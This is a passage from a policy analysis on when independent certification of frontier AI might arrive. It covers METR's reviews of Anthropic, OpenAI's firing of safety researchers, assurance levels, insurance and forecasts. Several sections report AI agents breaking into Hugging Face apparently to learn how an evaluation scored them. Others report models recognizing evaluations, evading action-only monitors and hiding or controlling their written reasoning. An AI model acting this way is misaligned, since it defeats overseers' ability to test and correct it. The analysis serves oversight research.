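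Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. The nuclear utilities' institute was even more secretive.

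Still, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different figure, and people without access to them cannot tell how large the difference would be.

METR has criticized Anthropic despite the secrecy. It accepted the company's case on sabotage in October 2025, and METR (2026) again received an unredacted version of the sabotage report for a review published in March. In May, however, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

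The next dispute was over Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said it was plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR, which could compare the two versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

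That review appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have contributed to this statement, but the timing alone can't prove it. METR had no power to make Anthropic change its position or hold back a model.

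### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees at AI companies who can talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on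 safety.

The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and working on safety doesn't excuse an employee who mishandles them. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, cautious employees will say little to evaluators if they don't know what they are allowed to say. A written agreement on what evaluators may ask and employees may answer would protect both.

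### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be accurate about one AI system and still mislead people about the company. For instance, the public version of a model may have strong safeguards while employees use a more capable version with fewer. A company can also change a model's instructions, filters or tools the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit has ruled out.

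| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Key systems, test records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training of other models | Early to mid-2026 |
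| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any relevant decision | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its release rules. The fourth level is for cases where even a determined cheater must not succeed, such as an agreement between the United States and China. The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

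The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced companies. METR's autumn work resembled the second level in length and in its use of interviews and internal data. But METR mainly examined the speed of research and did not test all of Anthropic's safeguards.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for a second-level audit, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Meeting the payment card standard could cost the largest American merchants far more.

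A deeper disagreement concerns what an AI certificate should apply to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because risks can come from any of its systems. Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should apply only to a particular version in a particular use. The same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and they think only the screening may need an outside check. The two kinds of audit could coexist, but an employer would learn little from a company-wide audit about whether its hiring software is fair, and auditing that software would reveal nothing about a secret model in the developer's laboratory.

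### Today's arrangements on the four tests

The same tests that gave steamboats a working date of 1853 give frontier AI none so far.

| Arrangement | Independent? | Written standard? | Refusal has consequences? | Covers most developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Mostly | No | No | No |
| US and UK government testing | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Yes | Yes, for management | Only commercial ones | Partly |
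| Auditors under the accord | Not yet known | Internal standards due 31 January 2027 | No | Six companies |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The law requires it | Not settled | Not settled | Large developers only |
| European Commission | Yes | Partly | Yes | No routine outside check |

METR is rated "mostly" independent because no developer owns it or pays it for these reviews, but it needs developers' permission to see anything important. Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund so that developers don't pay their evaluators directly, and Fathom reports that Anthropic also supports pooled funding.

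Standards are a weakness almost everywhere. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards for testing AI and for approving the testers. The FRONTIER AI Act would ask CAISI to develop some. Until standards are agreed, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model should pass.

The European Commission comes closest to meeting the criterion on consequences, since it can fine developers or require them to withdraw a model. It does not meet the criterion on coverage, because developers can release a model that neither the Commission nor an outside expert has examined. The voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut meet neither criterion.

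Illinois has the firmest date for a compulsory check in the United States, with its first audits due in 2028. If those audits met all four tests, the working delay would be about six years counting from the documentation of prompt injection, five from the ChatGPT breach, or two from the break-in at Hugging Face. Among the eleven older industries, only hoverboards had a working delay of less than six years.

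## Whether the shortening conditions hold for frontier AI

Only one of the seven conditions, that evaluators and draft laws already exist, clearly holds for frontier AI in December 2026. Another does not hold, because nobody has a reliable test of whether a general-purpose model is safe. The other five hold in part. An officially recognized body will probably exist by the end of 2028, but a working one is likely to take until well into the 2030s unless a law makes its approval compulsory.

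| Condition | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside payer | Partly present | Some insurers cover AI losses and others exclude them |
| Gatekeeper | Partly present | Cloud companies and large buyers have the power, but no evaluator's verdict yet shuts a model out |
| Prior body or draft | Present | Evaluators, state laws and federal drafts exist |
| Reliable test | Absent | Testers can check narrow abilities but not a whole model |
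| Few firms, shared fate | Partly present | The firms are few, but one firm's accident need not hurt the rest |
| Visible harm | Partly present | The July break-in was public, but the worst feared harms have not happened |
| State threat | Partly present | States are acting and Congress is not |

### Who pays when AI does harm

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, made available three optional clauses on generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. By April, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these clauses or their own versions (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

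It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but each record could apply to many policies or very few. In July, a Verisk executive who had helped write the clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A lawyer in the same article expected some insurers to charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it.

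Some insurers already offer AI cover. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) describes one that has explicitly added AI to its intellectual property insurance. Most policies still do not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so insurer and customer may have to argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it. When the August article *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* appeared, no insurer in the ordinary state-regulated market was selling a replacement for the excluded cover.

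The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced its plans in July 2025, combines inspection and insurance much as the Hartford boiler company did. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and insurance pays if the agent later causes a loss. Safer agents should get better terms. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, that another founder came from METR, and that an Anthropic founder has invested.

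Use of the AIUC-1 standard is spreading. The voice company ElevenLabs has insurance for its agents that depends on AIUC-1 certification, which required more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, began offering a joint certification with AIUC, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. But AIUC-1 covers agents that businesses deploy, so certification provides little information about the underlying models.

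The developers themselves may be unable to buy enough insurance for a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for one and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover it (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company's insurance did not fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

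Policy limits also weaken an insurer's reasons to inspect. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $50 billion, so it gains nothing extra by preventing the bigger accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Developers with weak safeguards would presumably have to pay investors more.

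AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because independent verification organizations have no money of their own at stake. It cites the American car insurers that fund an institute to rate cars for safety. The argument is strong for frequent, moderate losses, which give insurers data, but insurers would also be guessing about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

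### What the California lawsuit could change

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

If a court agrees, other developers will find it harder to argue that their agents' behaviour surprised them. A prior audit could help a developer show that it took reasonable care, and insurers would have a reason to ask for one.

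The case could also have little effect, since a settlement would leave the legal question open. Dattani and two colleagues (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. The three work at AIUC, which sells an alternative, but the steamboat law of 1838 gives their argument some support, since it also relied on lawsuits and few people brought them. A large judgment might even push more insurers to exclude AI. If audit reports can become evidence against the developers that commissioned them, some developers will want fewer findings in writing.

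### Buyers that could refuse

Many businesses use frontier models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a rule from one of those companies requiring audits could work like Chrome's rule on website certificates. However, Google develops frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud company that dropped an unaudited model might lose sales and part of its investment.

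Governments could require audits as customers, without passing a law. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues were still urging them to include audits in their purchasing rules, especially in health and defence, which suggests that audits were not yet a normal condition of sale. The paper also recommends that governments require explicit AI insurance from frontier companies that sell to them. Two of its many co-authors work at AIUC, which could profit from that requirement.

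Some large customers may already require audits in private contracts. That would help those customers, but a developer could still sell to everyone else without an audit. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, so no buyer can do much about that model.

### Evaluators and drafts

Frontier AI is better prepared than most older industries were. METR and the government institutes have staff and working methods, four states have passed laws, and Congress has two texts to start from. Commercial certifiers are expanding too. The accounting firm Aprio won accreditation in July 2026 to certify organizations against an international standard on AI governance (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). BSI advertises a mix of simulated attacks and conventional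 auditing in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are still no criteria for accrediting AI evaluators. In the older industries, a prior body or draft mostly sped up the founding of certification bodies, so this condition gives little reason to expect a working check on AI soon.

### Why a model has no boiler test

The boiler inspectors of 1852 had to answer a fairly simple question, whether the shell would hold. Their cold-water test measured only pressure, up to 50 per cent above the working limit.

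A general-purpose model has no such quantity. The same model can draft a letter, advise a patient or look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and a safe response to one request may be little evidence that the next will be safe. Testers cannot try every request, and they have no agreed way to make a test 50 per cent harsher than real use.

Running more tests helps mainly with common failures. Suppose an agent passes 5,000 independent tests that closely resemble real use. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

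3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.06%

An agent that passed 5,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 600 of every million conversations. If the true rate were one in a million, 5,000 tests would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a single failure. A business may accept those odds for an agent that might misquote a refund policy, but the testing is far too weak for a rare failure that could kill people.

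The product also keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The joint AICPA and AIUC scheme retests agents every quarter, so if a developer changed its agent every month, two of every three versions would go untested.

Unlike a boiler, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as reporting more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized evaluations. If a model can recognize a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Regulators have met this problem before with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

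AI agents, unlike boilers, can try to find out how they are being tested. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

Testers can partly compensate by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this check is getting weaker. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

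Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. If that continues, the most capable models will also be the hardest to check by reading their written reasoning.

Certification is still possible despite these problems. Regulators approve medicines without fully understanding how they work, because controlled studies can show what happens to patients who take them. Similar studies of frontier AI would be less reliable, because developers can change a model soon after it is approved, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

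Kalkar and colleagues draw on methods from other fields. American nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactors with experimental data before relying on them. Forensic laboratories can slip test cases into routine work so that examiners don't know which cases are tests. AI evaluators could similarly build tests from records of real use, though a capable model might still distinguish these tests from real use.

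The paper's most practical suggestion is to begin with the questions that evaluators can already answer reliably and add others as methods improve. The paper also proposes allowing "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a developer could not do better by withholding information. A first standard of this kind might cover information security, incident reporting and protection against known attacks. It would be useful, but it would not establish whether a model acts safely in situations that nobody tested, a weakness similar to one in the chemical industry's audits.

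### Skill, access and money

Evaluators need many of the same skills as model developers, and AI companies employ a large share of the people who have them. Nuclear utilities solved a similar problem by lending inspectors to one another. AI companies compete more directly and are unlikely to let a rival's engineers study their training methods. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors share specialists through subcontracting, with a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor.

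Developers' control over access and payment is harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked an agency's rating could take its business to another agency. They propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. A separate body would license evaluators, recheck samples of their work and withdraw the licences of bad ones, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. American public companies already pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors.

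These are good answers, but they need a law, because without one a developer can decline to pay into the fund and keep choosing its own evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord leaves that choice open because it does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Two companies could both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does lack these definitions.

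Governments could do the checking themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checking was expensive. They were also more involved where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while officials oversee them.

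Frontier AI looks more like aviation on those measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors could review company governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff, funded by both taxes and industry fees.

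They accept that private auditors may be quicker and more flexible, but private audits are less reliable when the auditor and the company share an interest. Their study describes who does the checking in each industry and does not measure how well the checking works. Public control can also weaken, as it did in aviation when the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX certification tasks to Boeing. A mixed system seems the most realistic choice for AI, if officials keep enough expertise to notice a bad private audit.

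### Six companies with separate fates

The leaders of the six companies that signed the accord can easily meet in one room, as the nuclear utilities' executives did. But an accident at one company affects the others much less than it did in the nuclear industry. Three Mile Island led to the closure of an undamaged reactor, while after the break-in at Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and other developers kept selling their models. One company's accident may even bring its rivals customers. Nvidia's interests also differ from the others' because it mainly sells chips.

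Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to want rules that bind everyone.

Lawmakers could create a shared fate among frontier AI companies by making them jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, as a proposal published by Lawfare suggests. If a company that could pay $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, the others would owe the remaining $80 billion. A version of the argument on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that firms might then monitor one another and insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do. Dattani and colleagues likewise favour a mutual insurer that would enforce standards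 and review incidents. Either plan could give AI companies something like the nuclear industry's insurer, but the most careful firms may resist paying for the least careful.

### Harm that people can see

The break-in at Hugging Face was public, and investigators traced it to particular agents. Kalkar and colleagues also cite AI agents that hacked into government data and leaked users' information. Such incidents give lawmakers a specific failure to prevent.

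Other harms are easier to dispute. In November 2025 seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that the companies' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A developer can argue that a user was already ill, much as asbestos companies blamed older working conditions. The catastrophes that most of the American proposals are meant to prevent have not happened.

The public is already worried. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. This level of concern makes a law easier to pass but does not determine what it should require.

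### How credible is the threat of a federal law?

A federal law is possible but does not look close, given President Trump's opposition. If the FRONTIER AI Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The executive branch has considered going further than the accord, judging by a July headline in Claims Journal about plans for a watchdog, modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to vet top AI models.

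The states are a more immediate threat. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is already in court. Differing state rules could also make developers more willing to accept a federal rule, as they did for boiler makers. But the federal draft from June would override some state laws, so Congress could reduce the pressure from states before putting anything in its place.

### Historical delays and forecasts of AI progress

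The older delays give very different dates depending on where the count starts:

| Delay | Counted from the ChatGPT breach, March 2023 | Counted from the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years (website certificates) | 2030 | 2033 |
| 9 years (payment cards, garments, nuclear plants) | 2032 | 2035 |
| 20 years (aviation and the estimated median) | 2043 | 2046 |
| 37 years (steamboats) | 2060 | 2063 |

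If short forecasts of AI progress are right, all of these dates are late. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, the year Illinois begins its audits.

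Longer forecasts leave more time for a certification body to form and begin work. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If full automation came in 2040, a certification body that took seven or nine years to appear would have between 5 and 10 years to work before then.

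Faster AI progress could shorten the wait for independent certification bodies, because AI can help run tests and more capable agents may cause more incidents. It also makes each audit less informative. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a yearly audit now covers about as much change as an audit every two years once did.

### Conditional estimates

Founding here means that a government has licensed or designated an outside body to assess frontier AI. Under a definition that counts METR's review of October 2025, the founding date has already passed.

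In all six older industries with a prior body or draft, the founding delay was 2 to 26 months. A 26-month delay starting in July 2026 would end in September 2028, and the first designations under California's law are expected by 2028. If the state laws survive, the chance that at least one independent certification body for frontier AI exists by the end of 2028 is about 90 per cent. If Congress overrides them first, the chance is closer to 50 per cent, because a federal agency would need time to write its own licensing rules.

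A working body depends mostly on who can enforce its refusals:

| What happens by the end of 2028 | Chance of a working body by the end of 2030 | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| A law lets an evaluator's refusal stop a release | About 50% | Around 2030 |
| No such law, but insurers, cloud companies or large buyers require approval | About 15% | Mid-2030s |
| Neither | Under 5% | After 2036, if ever |

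The older public checks on steamboats, medicines and aircraft were all working within two years of being founded. It is far from certain that checks on AI would start working as quickly, because evaluators lack an agreed test and a weak law could have the same flaws as the 1838 US steamboat law.

The second estimate uses the six private and industry-owned bodies that eventually worked. From founding, they took about 5 months, 1 year, 5 years, 8 years, 9 years and 12 years to work, a median of 6.5 years. Adding that to the end of 2028 gives mid-2035. Only the bodies for hoverboards and garment factories took less than two years, and in both cases engineers already understood the hazard, so the chance that an AI body would work that soon is lower than two in six.

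In the third case, none of the five older industries without a gatekeeper had a working check within ten years of the first harm. For frontier AI, ten years from the break-in at Hugging Face is July 2036.

These percentages are judgements based on a handful of cases, and a single catastrophe could change them. Such a catastrophe would probably make a law more likely, but it would not produce the missing test.
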